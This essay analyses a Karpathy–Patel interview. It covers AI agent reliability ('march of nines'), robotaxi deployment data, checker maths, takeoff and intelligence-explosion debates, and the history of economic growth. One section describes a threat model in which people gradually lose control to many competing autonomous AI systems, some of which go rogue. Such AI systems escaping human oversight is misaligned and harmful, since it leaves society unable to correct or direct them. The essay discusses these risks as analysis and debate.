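Karpathy explained the gap between an impressive demonstration and a dependable product with what he calls the "march of nines". A demonstration that works 90 percent of the time has its first nine, and he said that each further nine (99 percent, 99.9 percent and so on) takes about the same amount of work. Going from 90 to 99 percent removes 90 failures per thousand attempts, reaching 99.9 percent removes nine more, and reaching 99.99 percent removes less than one. Observers therefore see progress slow down even though the engineers are working as hard as ever.

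Long tasks make the later nines valuable. If each of a task's *n* steps succeeds with probability *p*, and one failure ruins the whole task, then the task succeeds with probability *pⁿ*. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) adds a formula for how often a person must check the work. To keep the chance of an error between checks below 10 percent, the agent can work alone for log 0.9 / log *p* steps, rounded down.

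| Success per step | 20-step task | 100-step task | Steps between checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 12% | almost 0% | 1 |
| 99% | 82% | 37% | 10 |
| 99.9% | 98% | 90% | 105 |
| 99.99% | 99.8% | 99% | 1,053 |

An agent with one nine of reliability needs constant supervision. With three nines, it can work alone for about a hundred steps. Each added nine therefore cuts the supervisor's work by a factor of ten, so later nines can be worth the effort even though they remove few failures.

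The formula is only a starting point, because real steps depend on each other. An agent may notice an error and fix it, or one error may lead to others. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) lists evidence that errors lead to others, including experiments in which an agent's accuracy fell after researchers planted mistakes in its earlier work. In *Beyond pass@1* (2026), ten open models succeeded on 76 percent of short tasks and 52 percent of very long ones, and for most of them the drop was steeper than the formula predicts. Giving the agents a memory of earlier events did not help any of the ten on long tasks and hurt six, which suggests that notes may not easily replace continual learning.

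In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, Mittal (2026) found that the simple formula fits well and projected a 24 percent success rate on hundred-step tasks, or about 98.6 percent per step, which is nearly two nines. Larger models did better on each step, but even the strongest levelled off well short of perfection.

Karpathy thought his team had got through two or three nines in his five years at Tesla, or one every 1.7 to 2.5 years. At that pace, an agent that is 90 percent reliable would take roughly 7 to 10 years to reach the fifth nine he mentioned. Karpathy never did this calculation himself, but it is based on his remarks and can produce a figure close to his decade. The result depends heavily on where the agent starts and how reliable it must become. An agent starting at Mittal's 98.6 percent would need only two to three years at the same pace to reach 99.9 percent, which is enough for most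 20-step tasks.

The rule also concerns the work each nine takes, not the time, so Mowshowitz's point about today's huge investment applies here too, and AI companies may add nines faster than Tesla did.

### Self-driving cars from 1986 to 2026

Karpathy said that many of his intuitions came from self-driving. He traced its demonstrations back to a truck at Carnegie Mellon University that drove itself on roads in 1986. In about 2014, a friend at what is now Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, took him for a ride around Palo Alto. The car drove perfectly, and he thought the product was very close. More than a decade later, he told Patel that self-driving was still "nowhere near done". He said there were few cars and they cost too much to run. He also suspected that more people were helping them from remote centres than passengers realised, though he said he knew nothing specific about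 Waymo's system. He would consider self-driving finished when it was so widespread that people no longer needed a driving licence.

Waymo has grown a great deal since then. *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* (Herger, 2026) relays Bloomberg estimates that add up to more than 3,600 cars in 13 American metropolitan areas at the start of September 2026. Customers took 1,528,823 driverless rides in California alone that month, about 357,000 a week, according to *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026). In late October the company added nearly 250 square miles to its service in five areas within a week, according to *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities* (Lambert, 2026). Karpathy's doubts about the cost still have some support, because Waymo's cars now drive nearly half their miles without a passenger.

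Karpathy preferred Tesla's approach, which he considered easier to scale because its cars need fewer sensors. So far Tesla is well behind Waymo. Its robotaxis had driven 380,000 miles without a human monitor in the car by late July 2026 and passed one million by 3 September (James, 2026, *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million*). Waymo's customers took more rides in California in September alone than the total number of unsupervised miles Tesla's robotaxis had driven by the start of that month. Tesla has also begun carrying passengers in Austin in the Cybercab, which has no steering wheel, and the US road safety regulator is evaluating the rollout (Stanciuc, 2026, *US safety regulator says it is evaluating Tesla's Cybercab rollout*).

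Tesla's safety figures show how hard it is to confirm the later nines. In July, its head of AI said its robotaxis had driven 380,000 unsupervised miles with "zero notable incidents" (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'*). In the interview, Patel put the human average at one mistake every 400,000 miles. A driver exactly that good would have about a 39 percent chance of covering 380,000 miles without a mistake, so the clean record is almost no evidence that the cars are better than people. Testing a system that rarely fails takes a very large number of attempts, and each further nine takes ten times as many.

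By Karpathy's standard, self-driving is still unfinished 40 years after the truck and about 12 years after his perfect ride. But it is now an ordinary paid service in more than a dozen cities, and most people would probably call that a product. If agents develop the same way, they may become useful in many places long before they meet his definition.

### How far the comparison holds for agents

Patel doubted that agents would need to follow that path. He argued that self-driving teams had spent much of their time on basic perception and common sense, such as getting a car to understand a person waving it down, and that language models already have this kind of general understanding. Using one in a new job should therefore be like taking a finished self-driving car to a new city, which is hard but does not take ten years.

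Karpathy agreed that the models were more general than a driving system but was not sure how much that generality provided without extra work. The reliability results partly support his doubt. In the tests by Rabanser and colleagues, most models coped well when a tool broke or data arrived in a different format, but many did worse when the researchers reworded the instructions without changing their meaning. The models' general understanding did not make their behaviour consistent. Waymo's recent expansion supports Patel's point about new cities. Waymo's *From the road* (2026) announced that the service opened to anyone in San Antonio, San Diego and Tampa on 14 October 2026. Waymo could do that because its cars were already reliable, which agents in late 2026 are not.

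Mistakes also matter much less in many jobs than they do in driving. Karpathy granted this for vibe coding but not for software that companies depend on, where a single error can expose the personal data of millions of people. He thought bad software could do almost unlimited harm. Patel added that an agent would do a human's seven years of work, and make the mistakes that go with it, in far less time.

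Much work falls between those extremes, where the outcome depends on whether a person checks the result before anyone uses it. Rabanser and colleagues argue that an agent that succeeds on 90 percent of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but an unacceptable replacement for a worker. To pass Karpathy's hiring test, an agent must be able to replace a worker. But the test cannot require five nines at every step, because interns often make mistakes. They keep their jobs because they usually notice their mistakes, or ask before doing damage. Agents had not learned to do this reliably. In a study of 2,518 runs cited in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, they rarely caught their own errors.

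If software can catch the errors instead, agents can be useful with fewer nines, and programming offers the best chance of that. *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?* (2026) gives a formula for how much a checker helps. If a step succeeds with probability *p*, then with a checker it succeeds with probability

*p′* = *p*(1 − *fb*) + (1 − *p*)*cr*

where *c* is the share of errors the checker catches, *r* the share of caught errors that the agent then repairs, *f* the share of correct steps the checker wrongly flags, and *b* the share of those false alarms in which the "repair" breaks something.

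Suppose a checker catches 80 percent of errors, the agent repairs 80 percent of those, 5 percent of correct steps set off a false alarm, and a fifth of the false alarms lead the agent to break a correct step. An agent that gets 95 percent of steps right improves to about 97 percent, and its success rate on a 20-step task rises from 36 to 57 percent. But if the agent gets 99 percent right, the same checker lowers its success rate on that task from 82 to 76 percent, because it now causes more errors than it fixes. A second language model acting as judge can easily behave like this.

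A good software test almost never rejects correct code, so it stays useful however reliable the agent becomes. It also makes an agent's inconsistency matter less. If GPT-5.6 Sol solves 21 tasks at least once in three tries and a test can pick out the right attempt, the user gets all 21 instead of the 14 it solves every time. For code with good tests, this is a strong answer to Karpathy's argument, and his own Rust rewrite is an example.

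The answer is weaker where nobody knows in advance what the right result looks like. Karpathy could test the Rust code against his Python version, but no test would have shown an agent that nanochat had become too long and clumsy to teach from. Becker and colleagues found early evidence of the same problem in their trial, where agents often got the core of a job right but left out documentation and tests that the projects' maintainers required. Tests also commonly miss security holes, so a program can pass them all and still let an attacker in.

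Patel also pointed out that each new robotaxi requires building a car, while another copy of an agent costs little to run. Karpathy agreed and said that "bits are a million times easier" than anything physical. He still expected delays from law, insurance and public resistance, and wondered what the equivalent for agents would be of putting a traffic cone on a Waymo to stop it. Once agents are reliable, cheap copies could let them spread much faster than robotaxis. Cheap copies help less with making agents reliable, except where a test can choose the best of many attempts.

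## The claim that the intelligence explosion is already under way

Many people expect an intelligence explosion soon after one AI system can do a researcher's job, because AI systems cost so little to copy. Patel asked Karpathy to set aside the language models of 2025 and imagine true AGI, with a million copies of Karpathy working in parallel. He then asked whether that would set off an explosion. Karpathy said he expected one, "but it's business as usual because we're in an intelligence explosion already".

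Careful listeners reacted very differently to the interview. A writer for the newsletter Understanding AI found himself agreeing with it. Mowshowitz wrote that he did not know how to respond to someone who thinks an intelligence explosion is in progress but leaves its feedback effects out of his forecasts.

### From compilers to GDP

The argument began earlier in the interview, when Patel observed that compilers, automatic code checkers and better programming languages had all made programmers more productive without causing an intelligence explosion. He distinguished these tools from a machine that replaces the programmer. Karpathy would not draw that line, saying he had a hard time telling where AI begins and stops because he sees it as an extension of computing.

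A compiler turns a readable language such as C into the low-level instructions that programmers used to write by hand. Type checkers catch one class of mistake automatically, and editors colour the code to make it easier to read. Karpathy also asked why people don't count search engines as AI, since ranking web pages is an AI problem and Google early on thought of itself as an AI company. With each of these tools, programmers did a little less of the low-level work, and he sees autocomplete and coding agents as continuing that trend. When Patel asked how to chart progress towards AGI, Karpathy was tempted to reject the question, and asked how anyone would chart the progress of computing since the 1970s.

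Karpathy sees nothing new in talk of self-improvement at AI laboratories, because programmers already use each generation of tools to build the next, which is recursive self-improvement in a broad sense. Engineers at the laboratories work faster with Google Search, autocomplete and Claude Code, and this helps them build a better language model. Understanding AI counts more than 30 places where Meta used Llama models to prepare the training data for Llama 3, by filtering out poor text or writing better text. It predicts that AI will do more of this work over time, but that it will be many years, if ever, before companies stop employing people to oversee it.

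Karpathy then moved from software to the whole economy. He described the curve of gross domestic product (GDP), the total value of what an economy produces, as "an exponential weighted sum over so many aspects of the industry". He had once looked for AI's effect in that curve, expecting it to push GDP up, but could not find it, and he could not find the effects of computers or mobile phones either. He attributes this to diffusion. A technology arrives unfinished, as the iPhone did without its App Store, and spreads so slowly that its effects average out with other changes in the economy. He expects AI to spread the same way and to "add up to the same exponential".

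Karpathy said the intelligence explosion has been under way for the past few decades, and the automation behind it for the past few hundred years. He compared the present, seen from space, to a firecracker going off in slow motion.

The figure of 2 percent came from Patel. Karpathy had said only "the same exponential", and Patel asked whether he meant that AI would simply keep the economy on its 2 percent path, as the internet had. "Yes, my expectation is that it stays in the same pattern," Karpathy replied. Patel then titled a chapter of the video "AGI will blend into 2% GDP growth", which makes the number look like Karpathy's own. Mowshowitz pointed out that nobody mentions it until the following chapter. Karpathy also held the view tentatively. He called himself "pretty willing to be convinced one way or another", and after Patel made his case for faster growth, he said only that he did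 not feel it intuitively.

Mowshowitz accepted that computing could be seen as one long act of self-improvement, but added, "It's not obvious what that reframing pushes one towards." The complaint is fair, because placing compilers and AI researchers on one continuum doesn't show how fast progress will be from here. Someone could accept all of Karpathy's examples and expect growth of either 2 percent or 20 percent.

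### "Extremely vertical" at 2 percent

Karpathy combined three independent claims. He said that AI is the same kind of thing as earlier automation, agreed that the growth rate would not change, and said that the exponential would get "extremely vertical", making the world "very foreign" to live in.

The steady growth rate conflicts with the vertical curve. An economy that grows by 2 percent a year becomes 22 percent bigger in ten years and doubles in 35 (ln 2 / ln 1.02), however large it already is. On a logarithmic scale, where equal percentage changes take up equal heights, its path is a straight line. So in percentage terms, a curve cannot both stay at 2 percent and get steeper.

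Patel tried to clear up the ambiguity. He asked whether AI was continuous with a "hyper-exponential" trend, in which the growth rate itself rises, and Karpathy said yes. Less than three minutes later, Karpathy also agreed that the rate would stay the same. Mowshowitz asked, "Don't you have to pick a side?" and complained that Karpathy wanted an accelerating explosion while also treating 2 percent growth as a law of nature.

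The most charitable reading is that Karpathy was picturing an ordinary chart with output in dollars on the vertical axis. An economy of 100 units that grows by 2 percent a year adds 2 units in the first year, 4 units a year after 35 years, and 8 after 70. Over 350 years it grows about a thousandfold, and half of the increase comes in the last 35 years, so the curve looks almost vertical at the right-hand end of the chart even though the growth rate is constant.

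But on that reading, AI explains little. A chart of the same growth ending in any earlier year would have the same wall at its right-hand end. In *The Gentle Singularity*, the June 2025 essay in which he announced that the takeoff had started, Altman wrote of exponential progress that "it always looks vertical looking forward and flat going backwards". An economy 22 percent larger than today's would also not feel very foreign. If life in the 2030s is to be strange at 2 percent growth, the strangeness has to come from how the economy produces things rather than how much it produces.

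Karpathy may have meant that "vertical" describes what machines can do and how much of the work they take over, while measured output rises gradually as before. This reading fits his other remarks about the future best, but it weakens his evidence. If GDP can grow smoothly while machines' abilities shoot up, then smooth GDP growth in the past is not evidence that those abilities will rise gradually.

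### What averaging can do

Karpathy's remark about a weighted sum is a good explanation of how a technology can matter a great deal without visibly affecting GDP. A model with invented numbers illustrates this. Suppose that each major technology eventually raises output by 10 percent, and that a new one arrives every five years. Average growth is then ln 1.1 / 5, or about 1.9 percent a year. If each technology takes 40 years to spread, eight are spreading at any one time, and nobody could pick out the effect of a single one from total output.

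If each technology took only ten years to spread, the curve would be bumpier, because only two would be spreading at once, but average growth would still be 1.9 percent. Slow diffusion smooths the curve and delays the gains. The long-run growth rate depends on how much each technology adds and how often a new one arrives. If AI helped people invent things twice as fast, so that a new technology arrived every two and a half years, growth would eventually rise to 3.8 percent, even if each one still took 40 years to spread.

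Slow diffusion alone doesn't support Karpathy's forecast. AI must also be no bigger than earlier technologies and must not speed up the arrival of later ones. Patel questioned both assumptions, saying that a machine that replaces human labour differs in kind from earlier tools and might produce the next self-driving car and the next internet faster. Karpathy answered that computers and self-driving cars are labour too, and that this has already been happening as business as usual. A better defence would be that inventions may be getting harder to find, so an economy needs ever better tools just to keep growing at 2 percent. Patel's paraphrase, that the internet "helped us stay on" the path, comes close to this.

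Averaging also has a mathematical limit, because when one part of an economy keeps growing faster than the rest, its share of the total rises and it raises the average growth rate. *A slow takeoff might still look fast*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes an economy with one part driven by AI and another driven by everything else. AI progress in this economy is gradual, but it barely affects the total until shortly before AI dominates.

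Suppose the AI part of the economy starts at 1 percent of output and doubles every year, while the rest grows by 2 percent a year. Total output grows by 3 percent in the first year, 9 percent in the fourth and 38 percent in the seventh, even though the AI part grows at the same rate throughout.

Karpathy's main objection to Patel was that faster growth presupposes "some discrete jump", when a complete human mind in a box becomes available for any problem. In this example, growth speeds up more than tenfold without such a jump. For total growth to stay at 2 percent, the fast-growing part would have to slow down as it got larger, or its products would have to get so cheap that people spent a shrinking share of their money on them. Either could happen with AI, but gradual progress alone does not cause it.

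### Good's explosion and Christiano's test

I. J. Good's intelligence explosion starts when a machine first surpasses people at all intellectual work. In a 1965 passage, which Gizmodo reprints, he called that machine the last invention that people need ever make. It would design its successors without them. Karpathy's version has no such threshold, and people have been involved from the beginning. A compiler speeds up a programmer, but the programmer still has to think of the next compiler, so the process can go only as fast as people can think and decide.

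The loops that involved compilers and search engines therefore had people in them, and Karpathy does not expect people to stay there. Near the end of the interview, in remarks that Mowshowitz quotes, he described a transitional period in which people who understand a lot can remain in the loop and push things forward. "In the long-term, that probably goes away," he said. This is the weakest point in "business as usual", because he forecasts the speed of the loop from a period when people were still in it.

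The philosopher Nick Bostrom classified takeoffs by how long they last, without relying on a threshold. In his definitions, which AI Impacts quotes, a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. By that measure, Karpathy's gradual path could count as a slow takeoff.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, proposed measuring takeoff by economic growth. In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) expected a slow takeoff, meaning that the economy would double over some four-year period before it doubled over any one-year period. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19 percent a year, which is very fast by ordinary standards. Patel's expectation of 20 percent growth almost exactly matches Christiano's slow takeoff, while Karpathy's 2 percent would not count as a takeoff by this measure.

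Christiano started from nearly the same premises as Karpathy. He argued that "it's easier to build a crappier version of something", and that a cruder AGI would have almost as big an impact as a finished one. When others objected that AGI would improve itself, he replied that the cruder version would too, only more slowly. But he concluded that weaker systems would have radically transformed the world by the time anyone built AGI, so that "everything is already going crazy". He expected weaker systems to come before stronger ones, but did not infer from this that the steps between them would be slow.

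*Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, argues that a gradual takeoff can still be steep, and compares it to Mount Everest, where each point is barely higher than its neighbour. The essay discusses a model by Tom Davidson, who estimated that AI would take about three years to go from being able to do 20 percent of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them. He expected significantly superhuman AI within a further year.

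When Karpathy told Patel that a discrete jump had no historical precedent, Patel offered the Industrial Revolution, and Karpathy was suspicious of the old data. Christiano, though he was arguing against a jump, gave two other possible precedents. He called nuclear weapons the biggest exception to his rule that cruder versions come first. He thought the best argument for a jump was that humans have achieved far more than chimpanzees with brains that are not so different. He discounted it because evolution never selected chimpanzees for anything like scientific ability, while engineers will select AI for usefulness at every stage.

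Karpathy allowed that growth could jump, but said this would require an "overhang", a stock of unused potential that some new thing suddenly unlocks, and gave a new energy source as an example. Mowshowitz replied that superintelligence might supply one. Even if it only designed a fusion power plant that people could build in a reasonable time, the cheap, clean energy would disrupt the growth trend. Karpathy could answer that building the plants would take decades. But he could not easily deny that machines will invent such things, because when Patel said that superintelligence implied abilities people lack, Karpathy counted inventing new things as automation too.

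Anthropic's economists have since modelled the American economy up to 2030 under three sets of assumptions about AI's abilities, in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026). In the modest scenario, AI adds less than half a percentage point to growth by 2030. Anthropic's summary, *What will our economic future look like?*, compares this effect to the internet's and notes that it would be hard to see in economic data, which is very close to Karpathy's forecast. In the extreme scenario, AI outperforms people at nearly every kind of knowledge work and growth reaches 15 percent a year, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy* (2026).

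| Forecast or test | Growth per year | Time for output to double |
|---|---|---|
| Karpathy's expectation | 2% | 35 years |
| Anthropic's extreme scenario | 15% | 5 years |
| Christiano's slow takeoff | 19% | 4 years |
| Patel's expectation | 20% | 3.8 years |
| The one-year doubling in Christiano's test | 100% | 1 year |

Karpathy's view is unusual compared with the Anthropic scenarios. Even after people "take out all the physical stuff", as he put it, his definition of AGI requires about the ability that Anthropic assumes in its extreme scenario, but he expects the growth of its modest one. Anthropic also names self-improving AI as the likely cause of extreme growth, whereas Karpathy thinks AI is already improving itself and that growth will stay the same. The two forecasts differ on how very capable AI will affect the economy once it exists. They don't conflict on dates, because the scenarios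 end in 2030, before his decade is up.

Karpathy's claim that the intelligence explosion is already under way leads to the same GDP forecast as the claim that there will be no takeoff, but it implies far more capable AI. Someone who thinks AI will soon stall expects ordinary growth because the machines stay limited. Karpathy expects ordinary growth even though he thinks machines will gradually reach human level in about ten years, go beyond it and act more and more on their own.

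Christiano's test would miss a takeoff in ability that did not raise economic growth. The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky objected to it on roughly these grounds. He did not expect growth of 3,000 percent a year at any point. He mainly expected the economy to keep growing by 5 percent a year until "everybody falls over dead in 3 seconds". Karpathy's argument does not require this extreme scenario. But if Yudkowsky were right, GDP would give no warning, so a forecast of steady growth does not imply safety.

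### Losing control gradually

When Patel asked whether a civilisation full of fast, copyable AI systems would feel different, Karpathy said it would look really strange. He thought the most likely outcome was a gradual loss of understanding and control, as people added layers of automation everywhere and fewer and fewer of them understood how it all worked.

Patel replied that understanding and control are different things, since the directors of a chipmaker may understand little of what the company does, and the President of the United States has great power without matching knowledge. Karpathy called this a good pushback but still expected people to lose both. He could only describe the loss as he would in a science fiction novel, with many AI systems that compete with one another and become more autonomous over time. Some go rogue and others fight them off. Most begin as tools acting on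 behalf of particular people, who may still control their own systems, but society as a whole can no longer get the outcomes it wants.

In Good's argument, people fall behind because a machine outthinks them, whereas in Karpathy's picture they could lose control to many systems whose competition nobody governs, even if no single system were far cleverer than a person. A gradual pace helps less against this danger than against a sudden takeover. A society can respond to gradual change if it notices in time, but a gradual loss of understanding makes people worse at noticing.

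Mowshowitz, who disputed almost everything Karpathy said about growth, accepted this prediction. He considered it the baseline scenario if people first solved several other very hard problems. He was troubled that Karpathy neither attached an "unless" to the prediction nor suggested how to prevent it. Karpathy did later say that he feared a future like the film *WALL-E*, in which people are comfortable and helpless, and that this was part of why he worked on education instead of returning to a laboratory. Mowshowitz liked the aim but doubted that teaching people would change who was in control.

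Mowshowitz also described an argument he often sees in public debate. A speaker calls fast forecasts foolish, says that AGI will take ten years and arrive gradually, and concludes that life will stay mostly normal, with no risk of extinction or loss of control. Mowshowitz objected to the conclusion, not the timing, because ten years is not long and a gradual transition ends up in the same place. Karpathy does not conclude that there is no risk, since he predicts a loss of control himself. But he does infer from gradual change that the growth rate will stay the same, and his tone makes it easy for listeners to accept the rest of the argument.

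### Others who say that it has begun

Altman made a very similar announcement four months before the interview, and Fortune (2025) reported heated arguments about it on social media. He expected people in the 2030s to still love their families, play games and swim in lakes, but he also argued that the rate of technological progress "will keep accelerating".

In Altman's account, the money that AI earns pays for more data centres, which run more powerful AI. Robots might one day run the supply chain that builds more robots, from mining minerals to operating factories. Unlike Karpathy, Altman distinguishes today's self-improvement, which he calls "larval", from an AI system that rewrites its own code without help. He holds that the nature of this self-improvement can still change, which would also change the growth rate.

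Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, where Karpathy now works, went further in October 2026. He gave the Per Jacobsson lecture at the annual meetings of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the World Bank in Bangkok, and *Import AI 477* (Clark 2026) includes part of the text. "The singularity is here," he told economists, bankers and officials. He took the term from the writer Vernor Vinge, who in 1993 described a time when greater-than-human intelligence would drive progress and create still greater intelligence at ever shorter intervals.

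Clark's evidence was mostly about science. He cited AI's part in solving famous mathematical problems such as the Jacobian conjecture, its design of new viruses and its growing ability to run laboratory equipment. He also said that Anthropic's researchers were producing almost ten times as much code as in the company's first four years. He argued that for half a century most countries had employed more and more researchers while each researcher achieved less, and that AI could now reverse this. His argument responds directly to the best defence of Karpathy's 2 percent, that better tools only make up for ideas becoming harder to find. Clark expects the tools to speed up science as a whole.

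EconoTimes' *Anthropic Warns AI Could Transform US Economy by 2030* (2026) reports that he also cited an internal projection in which American output approaches $44 trillion by 2030. 财联社's *Anthropic联合创始人：AI有望令美国GDP提升近50% 但恐超出人类掌控* (2026), a Chinese news agency's account of the speech, puts present output at a little over $30 trillion and adds that the projection assumes continued technical progress. If both figures are in constant dollars, the economy would have to grow by nearly 10 percent a year for four years to reach $44 trillion. At Karpathy's 2 percent, it would reach about $33 trillion by 2030.

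The word "singularity" is a slightly odd fit for such a forecast. Vinge called it "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules", whereas Clark offered officials the output of an economic model. 财联社 also reports him saying that AI was still under human control and that only a few years were left to build safeguards. He described the early part of an acceleration, which makes his disagreement with Karpathy easy to test. Both men think that AI already helps to build better AI, but only Clark expects this to show up in growth over the next few years.

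Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, comes closest to Karpathy's forecast, though by different reasoning. *AI as Normal Technology*, his essay with Sayash Kapoor, treats AI as a technology on the scale of the Industrial Revolution that will reach the economy through the usual slow stages of invention, innovation and diffusion. Mowshowitz at first took Karpathy's answer on superintelligence to be the same view, but decided that it "kind of isn't" after hearing Karpathy's remarks about a foreign world and the loss of control.

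In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote to a machine learning conference in Seoul, Narayanan (2026) said that his framework is correct "unless and until" some discontinuity, such as recursive self-improvement, makes the future effects of AI look very different from its past ones. He takes that possibility seriously but is not very worried about it, because he sees no milestone that a company could reach in the laboratory that would suddenly put everyone out of work.

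Karpathy's position is harder to test than Narayanan's because he treats self-improvement as something that has been happening all along, whereas Narayanan treats it as something that might prove him wrong. If AI systems began to do most of the research that leads to their successors, Narayanan would have to ask whether his exception had arrived, but Karpathy could call the change another step on the continuum that started with compilers. Of Karpathy's three claims, only the one about growth could then fail in a way that everybody would recognise. Refuting it would take several years of growth well above 2 percent, and slow diffusion of AI would delay that evidence even if he were wrong.

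## Whether economic growth has been steady, and whether computers showed up in it

Karpathy's forecast rests on the claims that the growth rate has stayed roughly constant and that computers and mobile phones had no visible effect on GDP. Patel put the first claim more strongly in his summary at the top of the interview page, writing that AGI will blend into "the previous ~2.5 centuries of 2% GDP growth", whereas Karpathy gave no starting date. Economic historians have enough data to check both claims.

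### Growth per person, total growth and world growth

The 2 percent figure describes growth per person in the richest countries, and the United States is the usual example. Jones (2015), in *The Facts of Economic Growth*, puts American GDP per person, adjusted for inflation, at about $3,000 in 1870 and more than $50,000 in 2014. Between 1870 and 2007 it grew by 2.03 percent a year. The Great Depression cut GDP per person by nearly a fifth in four years, but by 1939 it had passed its old peak. The growth rate varied, from 2.5 percent a year between 1950 and 1973 to about 1.8 percent between 1973 and 1995, but it always returned to about 2 percent.

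Economists call the richest countries of any period the frontier, because they have to invent new methods, which other countries can then copy. Open Philanthropy's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth* argues that sufficiently advanced AI might cause an economic boom. But its account of past growth matches Karpathy's. It finds no sign that frontier growth has sped up since 1900 and some signs that it has slowed.

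Total output has grown much less steadily, because population growth has changed. Roodman's *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020), written while he worked for Open Philanthropy, shows American population growth falling from 2.9 percent a year in the 1820s to 0.7 percent in the 2010s. Ricochet's *Is America’s Nearly 150-Year Streak of Steady Growth at an End?* gives total American growth as 3.6 percent a year from 1948 to 1999 and 1.9 percent in the years after that. Total growth of about 2 percent a year is therefore a recent development in the United States.

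World output grows faster still. It doubled between 2000 and 2019, growing about 3.7 percent a year, because population was rising and poorer countries were catching up. Patel reminded Karpathy that Hong Kong and Shenzhen had grown by more than 10 percent a year for decades.

The summary on the interview page, which describes two and a half centuries of 2 percent growth, is roughly right about the last 150 years and wrong about the hundred before them. Angus Maddison estimated that GDP per person in Western Europe and the United States was $1,240 in 1820 and $26,200 in 2006, in 1990 dollars. It grew by 1.24 percent a year from 1820 to 1900 and by 1.94 percent a year from 1900 to 2006. If it had grown by 2 percent a year since 1775, it would have been about $270 in 1775, well below the $420 that Maddison estimated for the year 1000.

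### Britain from the Middle Ages to 1870

Britain industrialised first and kept unusually good records. *British Economic Growth, 1270-1870* (Broadberry, Campbell and colleagues, 2010) estimates annual output from sources such as the accounts of medieval manors, lists of dead farmers' possessions, wool exports and tin production. The figures cover England until 1700 and Great Britain afterwards.

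| Period | Population growth per year | Total GDP growth per year | Growth per person per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1270s to 1690s | 0.04% | 0.24% | 0.20% |
| 1700s to 1760s | 0.31% | 0.52% | 0.21% |
| 1760s to 1780s | 0.68% | 0.89% | 0.20% |
| 1780s to 1800s | 1.10% | 1.66% | 0.56% |
| 1800s to 1830s | 1.44% | 1.86% | 0.42% |
| 1830s to 1860s | 1.21% | 2.40% | 1.20% |

Total output and output per person can move in opposite directions. The Black Death cut England's population from 4.8 million in 1348 to 2.6 million in 1351. Total output shrank by 0.6 percent a year over the rest of the century, while output per person grew by 0.73 percent a year, faster than during most of the industrial revolution.

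During what is usually called the industrial revolution, from about 1760 to 1830, output per person grew only slightly faster than before. Most of the extra output went to feed and clothe a much larger population. Growth per person passed 1 percent a year only after 1830. Broadberry, in *British Economic Growth and Development*, adds that Britain overtook other countries largely because its economy rarely shrank, and that even its average growth of 0.48 percent a year from 1700 to 1870 was "not particularly fast".

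Patel told Karpathy that the industrial revolution raised growth from 0.2 to 2 percent. Both figures are right if they refer to growth per person, and the change took well over a century. Patel added that someone looking closely at 1770 or 1870 would not find a single key invention. The British figures fit his description, since growth per person rose from 0.20 to 1.20 percent a year over several decades.

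Karpathy also suspected that the records from before the industrial revolution were poor. They are, but this makes little difference to estimates of England's growth rate. If English income had grown by 2 percent a year from 1270 to 1700, the average person in 1270 would have lived on about 30 cents a year in 1990 dollars, which nobody could have survived on. If the estimate for 1270 is wrong by a factor of two, the annual growth rate over those 430 years changes by only 0.16 percentage points, so it was between almost nothing and 0.4 percent.

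### How the choice of period decides the answer

Income takes about 350 years to double at 0.2 percent annual growth and 35 years at 2 percent, so the average growth rate depends heavily on the starting year.

| Place and period | Growth per person per year | Time to double |
|---|---|---|
| Western Europe and US, year 1 to 1820 | 0.04% | about 1,700 years |
| England, 1270 to 1700 | 0.20% | about 350 years |
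| Britain, 1700 to 1870 | 0.48% | 145 years |
| US, 1870 to 2007 | 2.03% | 35 years |

An English official in 1700 with Broadberry's figures and Karpathy's method would have seen 430 years of uneven growth averaging about 0.2 percent a year, and would have expected incomes to double by about 2050. They doubled before 1870. Karpathy has about 150 years of evidence for 2 percent growth. His evidence is better because the American record is much smoother than the medieval English one, but the official's mistake shows that a long-run growth rate can change even after being stable for centuries.

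Karpathy gave Patel two descriptions of past growth, a hyper-exponential trend and a constant rate, and each is correct over some period. Growth has accelerated enormously over the past 10,000 years, but its rate in the leading economies has hardly changed in the last 150. Which period is the better guide for a forecast depends on why growth sped up.

### Why growth sped up

In Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, the explanation is that more people have more ideas. An invention costs the same to make whether ten people use it or ten million, so a larger population invents more without each person having to be any cleverer. Kremer combined this with the view of Thomas Malthus that for most of history better technology led to more people rather than richer ones. Output is *Ap*<sup>*α*</sup>, where *A* is the level of technology, *p* the population and *α* a number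 below 1, because land is limited and each extra worker adds less than the last. Population rises until income per person falls back to its usual low level. If each person contributes ideas at a rate *g*, then

growth rate of *A* = *gp*

growth rate of *p* = *gp* / (1 − *α*)

A population that is twice as large therefore has twice the growth rate. If the first doubling takes 1,000 years, the next takes 500, the one after that takes 250, and infinitely many doublings fit into 2,000 years. This is hyperbolic growth. In exponential growth, every doubling takes the same time and the population never reaches infinity.

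Kremer's population estimates run from about 125,000 a million years ago to 5.3 billion in 1990, and the growth rate rose roughly in line with population until the mid-twentieth century. He also compared regions that had no contact for thousands of years, such as the Americas and Australia. Technology and population grew faster in those that started with more people, as the theory predicts.

The pattern ended when world population growth peaked at about 2 percent a year in the 1960s. It has since fallen to about 1 percent. Kremer argues that when incomes rise far enough, people have fewer children, so extra output no longer produces extra inventors. This helps explain how rapid acceleration could give way to steady growth. It also leaves open whether something other than people could supply the ideas, which is why forecasters of an AI boom often cite Kremer.

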